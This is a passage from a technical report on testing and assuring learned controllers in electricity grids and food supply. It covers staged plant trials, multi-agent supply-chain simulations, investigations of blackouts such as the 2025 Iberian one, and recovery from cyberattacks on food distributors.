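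Two remedies worked. One was the training in the last row of the table, which pooled the experience of all four stages in one shared model. The other was a cap on each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. The cap cut the untrained Qwen model's cost by 45% in the worst run and 22% on average, though an earlier comparison in the same paper found only a 3% cut in the average. The researchers knew total demand in advance, but a real shop would have to guess it, and too low a guess would stop the shop from responding to a surge.

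In the experiment most relevant to assurance, Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage of the chain on that stage's own costs, and the chain as a whole became more expensive than with no training. They attribute this to the local objective. But their successful training also scored each stage on its own costs, so the benefit may have come from pooling experience in a single model. Either way, good results on each stage's training objective would not have been evidence about the chain as a whole.

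None of these experiments involved food that spoils. In the beer game, surplus stock costs money to store but can still be sold later, while surplus bread is waste within a day or two. A budget of twice customer demand would let shops order twice as much bread as they sell and throw half of it away. The beer game also holds unfilled orders until stock arrives, but a shopper who finds an empty shelf goes elsewhere, and the till records no sale. An ordering program that forecasts from till records may then treat the missing sales as a fall in demand and order even less. An ordering agent for fresh food therefore needs to be tested in simulations that include expiry dates and lost sales, even if it does well in the beer game.

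### Testing a population of controllers

Controllers that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so an assurance case for a controller that many companies will use needs evidence about how many of these controllers behave when they operate together.

The simplest test simulates many copies of the AI at once. Developers can run one copy, then ten, a hundred and a thousand under the same weather and prices, and check whether the combined effect on, for example, grid frequency or a dairy's orders stays within limits. They should report the worst run as well as the average, and repeat the test enough times for the worst run to be informative. By the earlier rule of 3 divided by the number of trials, 30 runs without a disaster show only that its probability is below about 10%.

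A real market also mixes products from different vendors, older rule-based controllers and people. A model trained alongside copies of itself may rely on how those copies order, and nobody has shown that Long and colleagues' trained agents would do as well next to a rival's product. Five products can fill four stages in 625 ways, so testers have to search for the bad combinations instead of sampling a few at random.

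Shared forecasts need a separate test because their errors don't cancel out. Suppose a bakery supplies 100 shops, and each shop's forecast is typically wrong by 10 loaves. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 100 loaves. If all the shops buy the same forecast, their errors all go in the same direction, and the total is off by 1,000. The same applies to batteries that respond to one price forecast or warehouses that plan around one weather forecast. Testers should feed the same wrong forecast to every controller and measure the combined effect.

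The last test is for simultaneous failure, since a faulty update or the loss of a shared cloud service can disable every copy of a product at once. Testers should switch off all copies together, and also send them all to their fallbacks together, to catch surges in demand like the one from the five hundred warehouses. A grid operator is well placed to run such tests because every plant connects to its network. Food supply has no equivalent operator, and a supermarket chain or software vendor can usually test only the part of the chain it can see.

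## Trials and deployments on working plants

Engineers usually test a controller on a working plant in stages, giving it more influence over the plant at each stage. Simulation can't show how the controller will behave once it is connected to real valves and breakers, even if engineers simulate a thousand copies of it.

### Stages between simulation and full use

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control equipment to a simulated plant, which reveals mistakes in the connection. For example, the warehouse's learned controller might send a set point of 3, meaning 3 °C, to a refrigeration unit that reads set points in tenths of a degree. The unit would cool towards 0.3 °C, and the salads would come close to freezing. The test also reveals timing problems. A grid controller that needs 2 milliseconds on a researcher's workstation may need 150 on the plant's own hardware, which is too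 slow if frequency readings arrive every 100 milliseconds.

In shadow mode, the AI controller receives live data from the working plant, but its outputs go only to a log. This tests it on drifting sensors, missing readings and deliveries that nobody thought to simulate. The log can't show what the AI controller's decisions would have caused. If it proposes switching off the cooling in a cold store at 14:00 and the existing controller leaves it on, the reading at 14:15 comes from a store that stayed cold. Shadow mode can therefore test single decisions, but not a sequence in which each decision affects later readings.

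At the advice stage, operators carry out the recommendations they accept, so the plant responds to the learned controller's choices for the first time. The results make the controller look better than it is because operators filter its recommendations. If they reject the ten riskiest out of a hundred and nothing goes wrong, the ninety they accepted are poor evidence of what the other ten would have done. At the next stage, the controller would carry out all hundred by itself. Operators should record every rejection and the reason for it.

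Closed-loop control within narrow limits removes the filter, so engineers can see how the controller reacts to the effects of its own actions, including any oscillation or conflict with neighbouring loops. Widening the limits then takes the plant into states in which it has rarely operated. Installing the controller at more sites adds the combined effects studied in the market simulations.

Each stage also needs conditions for going back, which the owner should fix in advance, because afterwards it is easy to explain a bad result away. For the warehouse, they might be these:

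| Stage | Step back if |
|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | A command arrives late, in the wrong units or not at all after a restart |
| Shadow mode | A proposed action would break a limit, or live readings leave the range covered in training |
| Advice | Operators reject more than an agreed share of recommendations, or the food warms faster than predicted |
| Narrow closed loop | The food passes a limit, the thermostat steps in more often than expected, or staff take over |
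| Wider authority | Any of the above happens, or someone retrains the controller or changes the plant |

### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

The best-documented case that went through most of these stages was at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had failed at this task, partly because rain or snow could quickly upset the column.

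The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked it against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the team couldn't explain the controller's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). After these checks, operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand for six months.

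The controller moved the valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could return to conventional control at any time. The controller ran for all 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification, and replaced roughly 3,360 rounds of manual adjustment.

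Running for 840 hours without a failure is weak evidence about rare failures. By the earlier rule of 3 divided by the running time, it rules out only failure rates above about one in 280 hours, or 31 a year. A controller that failed on average once in 1,000 hours, or nearly nine times a year, would still have a 43% chance of passing the same trial.

There were no recorded takeovers, but some operators had doubts about the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The controller turned out to be right, or at least harmless, but a trial's results should include such calls just as they would include a takeover.

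The column has now run under learned control for more than four years, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, and the plant reports no problems related to the model. If it ran without a break, that is about 35,000 hours, which rules out failure rates above one in 11,700 hours. The lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. This gap matters less than it seems because "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Yoshiro Sakura of the plant.

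This record may not all belong to one controller. According to Yokogawa (2023), the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, the company reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. If the later account is right, the 840 hours belong to a version that is no longer in use, and the company needs to explain in more detail its claim that one model coped with a changed plant.

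The main benefit was a 40% cut in the steam previously used to hold the column's level. The comparison was with manual control during an earlier period, not under the same conditions.

### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

At Yokkaichi, one controller moved two valves. In 2025, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia used several coordinated agents to control the unit that removes acid gases. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and heat from steam then drives them out so the solution can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

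Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. The agents took over in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. Phasing is sensible for agents that affect one another, because if the unit begins to oscillate after the second phase, engineers know to suspect the agents added in that phase.

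The initial results were 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, a steadier process and a large drop in manual intervention. These savings may well be real, but Yokogawa gives no baseline, measurement period or number of interventions, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The baseline matters because a gas plant that processes 10% less gas will need less steam under any controller. An acid-gas unit also has its own safety system, so a good result there shows that learned control can work with such a system in place, but doesn't show that the agents are safe.

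*Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) describes another Aramco trial of learned control, in which an agent optimised a unit for separating natural gas liquids. The agent learned the trade-off between output and energy use, and how that trade-off shifted with prices.

### Google's cooling controller

The older and more famous example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, an AI began making recommendations, and managers decided whether to act on each one. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

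Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that Google moved on to direct control because operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. This is a practical weakness of the advice stage, because tired operators may start accepting or ignoring every recommendation, which would make the stage useless as a test.

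Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the one expected to use the least energy within its limits. It had eight safeguards. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checked them again before acting. Monitoring and communication between the cloud and the site continued without interruption between decisions. If the system broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could override any action.

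Google also narrowed the range in which the system could optimise, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. Savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so any other improvement in those months would be credited to the AI. Gamble and Gao do not report how many overrides or automatic transfers occurred, which would have been the most useful evidence about the safeguards.

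### A fairer comparison in two buildings

Before-and-after comparisons can badly misstate savings when the weather changes. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 MWh on a hot day and 60 on a mild one, and a learned controller cuts this to 95 and 50. With equal numbers of hot and mild days, it saves 9%. But if 80% of days were hot under the old controller and only 20% under the new one, average daily use falls from 92 MWh to 59, and the saving appears to be 36%.

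In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm similar to the data-centre one in two large cooling plants, one at a university and one at a site with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months they alternated it daily with the existing rule-based controller. They excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The energy savings were 9% and 13%. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, which made the comparison more demanding.

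The system had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature. It could always obey the limits on its actions, but could obey those on measured quantities only if its predictions were right. It broke the latter about as often as the old controller did. Some were too tight, and the team had to revise them during the trial. Luo and colleagues publish these violations, which makes their account more useful than a report of savings alone.

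The team also ran into a problem familiar from digital twins. The old controller had hardly varied its actions, so a network trained on its records often predicted energy use from the conditions alone. Before trusting the network, the team had to test whether its predictions changed sensibly with each action.

The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines ran close to full capacity and there was less to optimise. Such a controller would therefore save less than its average on a summer afternoon when the grid is short of power.

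Daily retraining makes the safety record harder to interpret. The network ran on alternate days for three months, so about 45 versions each ran for a single day. If each version is assessed separately, a day without failure rules out only failure rates above one in eight hours. Successive versions were probably much alike, so pooling their hours is reasonable to some extent, but the assurance case would need to include an argument for doing so.

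The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | Measured by | Compared with | Length | Disclosed about takeovers and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Earlier manual control | 35 days, then over four years | No takeover in 35 days, and no model-related problems later |
| Fadhili gas unit | Yokogawa and Aramco | Not stated | Not stated | Fewer manual interventions, without a count |
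| Google data centres | Google | Own past performance | Nine months | No counts |
| Two cooling plants | Google, DeepMind and the supplier of the old controllers | Tuned rules on alternate days | Three months each | Limits broken about as often as under the old rules |

In every case, the people who measured the results had helped to build or install the system. Trials on real equipment are also a small part of the research. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning in buildings tried it in a real building.

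Comparisons with the best conventional alternative, often model predictive control, are rarer still. Model predictive control repeatedly plans ahead using an explicit model of the plant. In one simulation cited in the same review, a learned controller held temperatures as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29% more energy. As late as October 2025, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) described a month-long trial as the first comparison of the two in an occupied house.

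### Greenhouses, beer and online orders

Food production has had one contest in which an outside organiser measured the results. In 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands held the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. Five teams each grew cucumbers remotely for four months in a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment, while human growers ran a sixth. The teams' algorithms chose set points for equipment such as heating, vents, lamps and irrigation, which an ordinary process computer carried out. One team did better than the human growers.

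The contest is good evidence that algorithms can manage a crop through a season, and the organisers published the losing results along with the winning one. It is weak evidence that algorithms do this better than people, because each team had only one compartment and the growers would have finished first or second a third of the time by chance alone. The teams also included people with horticultural expertise, so the contest didn't isolate what the algorithms contributed. Later editions used cherry tomatoes and lettuce.

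A brewery in Kyoto Prefecture has tried a learned temperature schedule for one of its beers. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes how Yokogawa's algorithm worked out the schedule in advance on a simulation of the fermentation. The algorithm's role was advisory, because the brewmaster reviewed the schedule, was free to refuse it, and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours, compared with 336 under the brewery's earlier practice of holding the temperature constant, and the beer met all the quality criteria.

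The two cooling plants are the closest of these cases to a refrigerated warehouse, since they use similar compressors. But Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of their temperature limits, because an office that is slightly too warm harms nobody. A critical limit for food must not be violated even slightly, so the same controller would need an independent thermostat before it was used to store food such as chicken.

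Automatic ordering has come closest to full authority. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that by October 2025 a learned controller managed replenishment for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba sold on its online shop Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its network chooses a target for total stock, and the base-stock rule turns that target into an order.

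If the milk shop's network sets a target of 150 cartons and 130 are in stock or on their way, the order is 20. A network that chose orders directly would have to learn that existing stock matters, and a poorly trained one might order another hundred. Xie and colleagues found that the rule sped up training, improved results and prevented obvious blunders. However, the rule is not a safety filter. They point out that the network can in principle learn to undo it, and the network could still choose a target of 10,000 cartons, so a shop would need a separate cap.

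Alibaba accounts for sales lost when a product sells out, which the beer game leaves out. Its training data include an estimate of those sales, based on the time of day when stock ran out. But the model used in training assumes that unsold stock keeps indefinitely, so it suits durable goods better than fresh food. It also assumes a fixed delivery time, and Xie and colleagues warn that the controller may hold too little stock if delivery times vary a lot.

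Alibaba's new version uses a single network for all products, while the earlier one trained separate models for groups of similar products. The change simplifies the work and lets data on popular products improve decisions about rarely sold ones. But one bad retraining could now affect every order, so each retrained version should be tried on a small share of products first.

### Which grid loops learned controllers close

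Learned controllers have so far acted mainly on equipment at the edge of the grid, where a mistake costs the owner money before it threatens anyone else's supply. Flexible demand is the clearest case. The data centres and cooling plants described above are large electrical loads under learned control, although their controllers were designed to save energy and did not adjust demand to suit the grid.

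Batteries are a less obvious case of AI control. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, combines machine-learned forecasts with an optimisation program that trades a battery's power and controls its charging. The forecasts lead to charge and discharge commands without a person approving each one, so they act as a controller, much like the milk shop's sales forecast. Revenue is the usual measure of success for such software, but it shows little about how the software would behave in a grid emergency.

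AI control can also start in power stations. DeepThermal, a machine-learning system, optimises combustion in four Chinese coal plants. It affects the plants' efficiency, while conventional controls still govern how they help to balance the grid.

Voltage control is mostly at an earlier stage. Engineers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is also testing advice tools for control rooms, have worked on emergency voltage control. When voltage collapses, the standard remedy is to disconnect customers automatically, often many more than necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained controllers to restore voltage safely, one of them with a barrier function, and tested them in simulation on a standard 39-bus grid. Good scores in that work and in the Grid2Op competitions are still simulation results. According to Malik,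 reinforcement learning still has limited use in real power systems, partly because it performs poorly on unfamiliar grid layouts.

The stages also work less well for fast grid loops. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), emergency control often has to act within tens of milliseconds. No operator can review a recommendation that fast, so the controller would have to go straight from shadow mode to closed-loop control. Shadow mode provides little evidence, because a local grid may have only ten serious disturbances a year. If a learned controller and a conventional one ran on alternate days, each would face about five a year. Five successes in a row rule out only failure probabilities above about 45%.

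Grid trials therefore have to rely more on hardware-in-the-loop tests than cold-store trials do, since these tests let engineers run thousands of simulated faults against the real control equipment. Engineers can also restore the advice stage by moving the decision earlier. A learned program could propose tomorrow's settings for a conventional load-shedding scheme, such as which feeders to disconnect first and at what voltage. An engineer would then have hours to check the settings, and the conventional relays would use the approved ones when a fault came.

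## Investigations of infrastructure failures

No published finding lists a learned controller as a cause of the failures described here. The grid failures came from protective relays, fixed control settings, manual switching and alarm software. In food supply, ordering and delivery systems stopped after intruders got into company networks. A learned controller would depend on the same relays, alarms and backup procedures, so its assurance case should cover how they have failed.

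### How the voltage rose in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two engineers from unaffected grids in Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the blackout as the first caused by excessive voltage.

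Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment, delivering no net energy. It is measured in megavars (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded. According to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, regional solar power leaves Spain's 400 kV grid very lightly loaded. Other equipment then has to absorb the surplus reactive power.

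In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth between parts of the European grid twice. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, raising the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, Spain had only about 58% of its reactor capacity connected, and operators had to connect the rest by hand.

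Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the panel's account of the last minute and a half.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnected in several regions |
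| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a DC line to France, disconnected |

The plants that reduced their output at 12:32 ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that such plants typically absorb about 0.2 MVAr per megawatt. Cutting 500 MW therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption just as the voltage was rising. The disconnection of the Granada plants removed another 165 MVAr. As the voltage rose further, more plants reached their overvoltage limits and disconnected, each removing more absorption.

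Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below the usual European ceiling of 420 kV. Relays at many plants measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the grid that operators watch is within limits. A controller trained to keep the 400 kV grid below 420 kV would have treated 417.9 kV as safe.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the power flowing through the lines, which can raise the voltage further. The panel's simulations show that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

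### Plants that did not respond as expected

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed power plants. In its report, published nine months before the panel's, it said that the grid's reactors worked correctly but could not make up for plants that failed to control voltage as the rules required.

The panel's findings partly support this. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and generators that fell short faced no financial penalty. The rules also allowed the renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor. According to EPRI, Spain had required voltage control capability for many years without using it, and the operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

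Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error, because the rules let the 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times and allowed some plants to disconnect above that same voltage. The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Its account deserves more weight than Red Eléctrica's, because the operator was judging its own conduct.

Grid operators can test whether each plant responds as its contract or the rules require. On an ordinary day, they can change a plant's voltage target by 1% and record how much and how fast its reactive power changes. They need to repeat the test at different times of day. A plant that responds correctly except between 11:00 and 16:00 complies 79% of the time, which would satisfy a 75% rule, but it would not have helped control voltage at 12:33, when the 2025 Iberian blackout occurred.

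A learned voltage controller needs these measurements too. If it is trained on a model in which nearby plants absorb 1,000 MVAr, but they actually absorb only 700, it will do too little. The refrigerated warehouse's 200 kW reserve needs a similar test, with unannounced requests, some on hot afternoons.

The panel also recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. A simple rule could do this, such as connecting a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a threshold for two seconds. The blackout is therefore a good argument for faster automation, but not necessarily for learned control.

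### Data centres that disconnect together

Grids can also lose demand suddenly. When voltage dips, data centres switch to batteries and backup generators to protect their computers. On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected.

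*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, explains the official investigation's finding that about 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip because many data centres count dips. They typically disconnect after three dips within a minute and stay off until someone reconnects them by hand. The wind farms in the South Australian blackout had a similar counting rule. Utilities reconnect lines automatically because most faults are brief, and data centres count dips to protect their equipment. Both settings make sense on their own, but nobody had checked them together.

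NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that disconnections of this kind have occurred in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022 and that planning studies did not predict them. NERC responded in May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, only the third it has issued. The text of the alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), calls on grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings, include them in grid models and install fault recorders. It also recommends, where possible, raising and lowering the supply voltage by 10% while the computers are running. Companies had to report on their progress, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

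Eleven weeks later, the largest such event yet hit PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. A conductor came loose on a line in northern Virginia, and the protection again worked correctly. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. About 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures.

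The event did little harm. Frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. But Dominion's area lost about 22% of its demand. The same loss would have been about 15% of the roughly 25,600 MW that Spain's grid was supplying when it collapsed.

Engineers have to test protection settings together because one plant's disconnection can push the voltage past another plant's limit. Suppose three plants disconnect at 436, 438 and 441 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. Each plant passes its own test because it stays connected until its limit. If a disturbance raises the voltage to 435 kV, all three stay connected. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects, which raises it to 439 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises it to 442 kV, and the third disconnects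 too.

Albustami and Taha automated this kind of check. For each possible event, their program calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and predicts which relays will trip next. If a plant's settings are missing, it uses a range of possible values and reports when the data are too poor to call the plant safe. In simulations that included a 2,000-bus grid, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays take to act. It covers only overvoltage relays, however, so it would miss a data centre's dip counter. For a learned controller, the joint test should also include the thresholds at which its guard or fallback takes over.

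### Alarm software that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working at 14:14, and the operators did not know. They received no alarms when three of the company's high-voltage lines disconnected between 15:05 and 15:42 after touching trees that the company had failed to trim. Just before 16:06, a fourth line, Sammis-Star, disconnected and set off the cascade, which according to EEPower spread across eight states and into Canada.

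The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was buried in about four million lines of code. GE Energy, which supplied the program, said that customers had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the running time, gives an estimated failure rate below one per million hours. That estimate may have been right even though the fault occurred, because at one failure per million hours, a hundred control rooms would together have almost one failure a year.

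NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations. It rejects explanations such as the trees or the failed alarm program, although a software bug was the popular explanation. This is a useful correction because software will sometimes fail and trees will grow, but FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and made sure that its staff, who had almost two hours to act, would notice a failed alarm system.

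An alarm system should therefore alert operators when it stops working. One common method is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm program sends every few seconds to a separate device with its own power supply. If the signal stops, the device sounds a horn. But a program can keep sending a heartbeat after its alarm function has failed. A better check creates a simulated fault on a test channel every few minutes and confirms that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. Engineers can test the whole arrangement by stopping the alarm program and timing how long staff take to notice.

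Food storage also needs an alarm for stuck temperature readings, because a stuck reading looks just like a steady temperature. In the frozen section of the warehouse, food at −20 °C takes four hours to reach −18 °C with the cooling off. If a stuck reading triggers an alarm after 30 minutes, staff have three and a half hours to respond. Without the alarm, a learned controller might keep the compressors off all night because its last reading was −20 °C.

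### How much people can do by hand

There is less public information about food-supply failures. Most of it comes from companies' statements to investors and customers, and it contains few technical details.

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies more than 30,000 locations in the United States and Canada, including Whole Foods shops. It discovered intruders in its computer systems on 5 June 2025 and took some offline, which limited its ability to fill orders (UNFI (2025)). Staff switched to processing orders by hand, and UNFI announced a return to normal about three weeks later. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports estimated lost sales of $350 million to $400 million. Extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient manual work cost about $20 million.

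These figures roughly indicate how much the company could still deliver. Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Back to Normal Operations After Cyberattack* reports that UNFI's sales in the previous quarter were $8.1 billion, or about $620 million a week. If the whole loss fell within those three weeks, UNFI lost about a fifth of its normal sales. The share lost was probably much higher in the first few days, before some systems came back.

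The Japanese drinks company Asahi took longer to recover. After a cyberattack on 29 September 2025, it suspended orders and shipments across Japan. Its breweries restarted within days, but staff had to take orders by telephone and fax, and the company could ship only part of its range. Asahi reported that its October beer sales were over 90% of the previous year's level, but its soft drink sales were about 60%. Electronic ordering returned in December, and Asahi did not expect normal deliveries until February 2026.

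A company can work out in advance how long manual ordering would keep its shops supplied. Let q be the share of normal volume that staff can handle by hand, and s the number of days of sales that shops hold in stock. Each day, stock falls by 1 − q of a normal day's sales, so it lasts

s / (1 − q) days

If staff can handle 60% of normal volume and shops hold two days of stock, the shelves are empty after five days. Fresh food with one day of stock runs out after two and a half. Raising that share to 80% doubles both times, which is still far short of three weeks. The company therefore also has to decide which products and shops come first.

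To measure q, a warehouse can process real orders on paper and count how many cases leave. The drill should include a busy day and last long enough for staff to get tired. Staff also need to keep the temperature records that the food-safety plan requires, because the warehouse may have to throw away food if it can't show that the food stayed cold. The company should repeat the drill because fewer employees will remember how to order without the program over the years.

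Incoming deliveries also need a limit. If farms keep sending the normal volume to a chilled warehouse and only 60% of it leaves, the warehouse's stock grows by 40% of a day's deliveries every day. Much of that food will spoil unless someone tells suppliers to send less.

### Restarting without the failed system

After a total blackout, most power stations need electricity from the grid before they can start. Operators therefore begin with black-start units, which can start without grid power, and use them to power small areas that they then join together. This process failed in several regions of Spain, including Galicia and Andalucía, where operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units did not start properly, and solar plants outside the operators' control made the small areas unstable. Voice communications also failed at distribution companies and power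 plants.

Portugal's transmission grid was restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public telephone networks.

Food companies can also get stuck if their recovery plan depends on the system that has failed. In spring 2025, the British supermarket chain Co-op shut down parts of its network to contain an intrusion, and shelves emptied in many of its shops. It gave priority to remote communities with few other places to buy food. Ordering began to recover in mid-May, and Co-op later put its lost sales at £206 million.

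A failure at a shared supplier can disrupt several companies at once. In November 2024, a cyberattack disrupted services at Blue Yonder, an American company that runs supply-chain software for retailers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost its usual warehouse system for fresh food and switched to a backup process. Morrisons later said the outage had hurt its Christmas sales. In the United States, Starbucks managers had to record employees' hours by hand. A fallback ordering program that ran on the same Blue Yonder service would not have helped.

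The restart plan should work even if nobody can reach the failed system. Staff need separate copies of recent stock records, suppliers' telephone numbers, and the last approved version of the controller with its settings. To test the plan, they can try to restore one warehouse's ordering from these copies, on a clean computer with no connection to the company network, and time the attempt.

When a learned ordering program restarts after an outage, it may mistake the low sales during the outage for a fall in demand. Staff can give it the sales records from before the outage, or use the base-stock rule until normal records have built up.

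### What investigations leave out

Major failures are too rare for us to tell from past records how often they will happen. The Iberian blackout is the only one of its severity in Europe in about 20 years. If such blackouts occur at random, that record is consistent with an average rate between one every 4 years and one every 800 years.

Hindsight makes the causes of a blackout look clearer than they were. Spain had lightly loaded lines, manually switched reactors and renewable plants operating at fixed power factor on many days without a blackout. Investigators can't tell from one blackout how much each condition contributed, so the panel used simulations to estimate what might have prevented it. Those estimates depend on grid models, and the South Australian investigation showed how much such models can omit.

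The panel also lacked important records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no recordings of the faults that disconnected their plants. Some clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the exact order of events, and the published sequence may omit some disconnections.

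Near misses often leave even less evidence. According to a passage from the panel's report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Europe's system for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds before it collapsed. The earlier power swings did not meet any of the criteria either. If the voltage had settled after those 16 seconds, the official record would have contained no voltage violation in Spain.

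There were some warnings. EPRI's presentation charts earlier hours of high voltage in Spain and earlier cases in which overvoltage protection disconnected plants. The panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe. It recommends that operators investigate every unexpected plant disconnection, even when customers notice nothing.

Food companies have little reason to publish near misses. If an ordering system fails at midnight and recovers before the morning deliveries, outsiders will probably never hear about it. The owner of a learned controller can still log every such failure, including how long it lasted, what staff did by hand and how much stock remained when the system recovered.

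## Studies of human supervision

Plans for learned controllers usually keep a person in charge who can reject a bad decision or take over when the controller fails. This protects a grid or a food supply only if that person notices the problem, knows what to do and has time to do it. An assurance case that relies on control-room staff therefore needs evidence that they meet these conditions.

### What automation leaves for people to do

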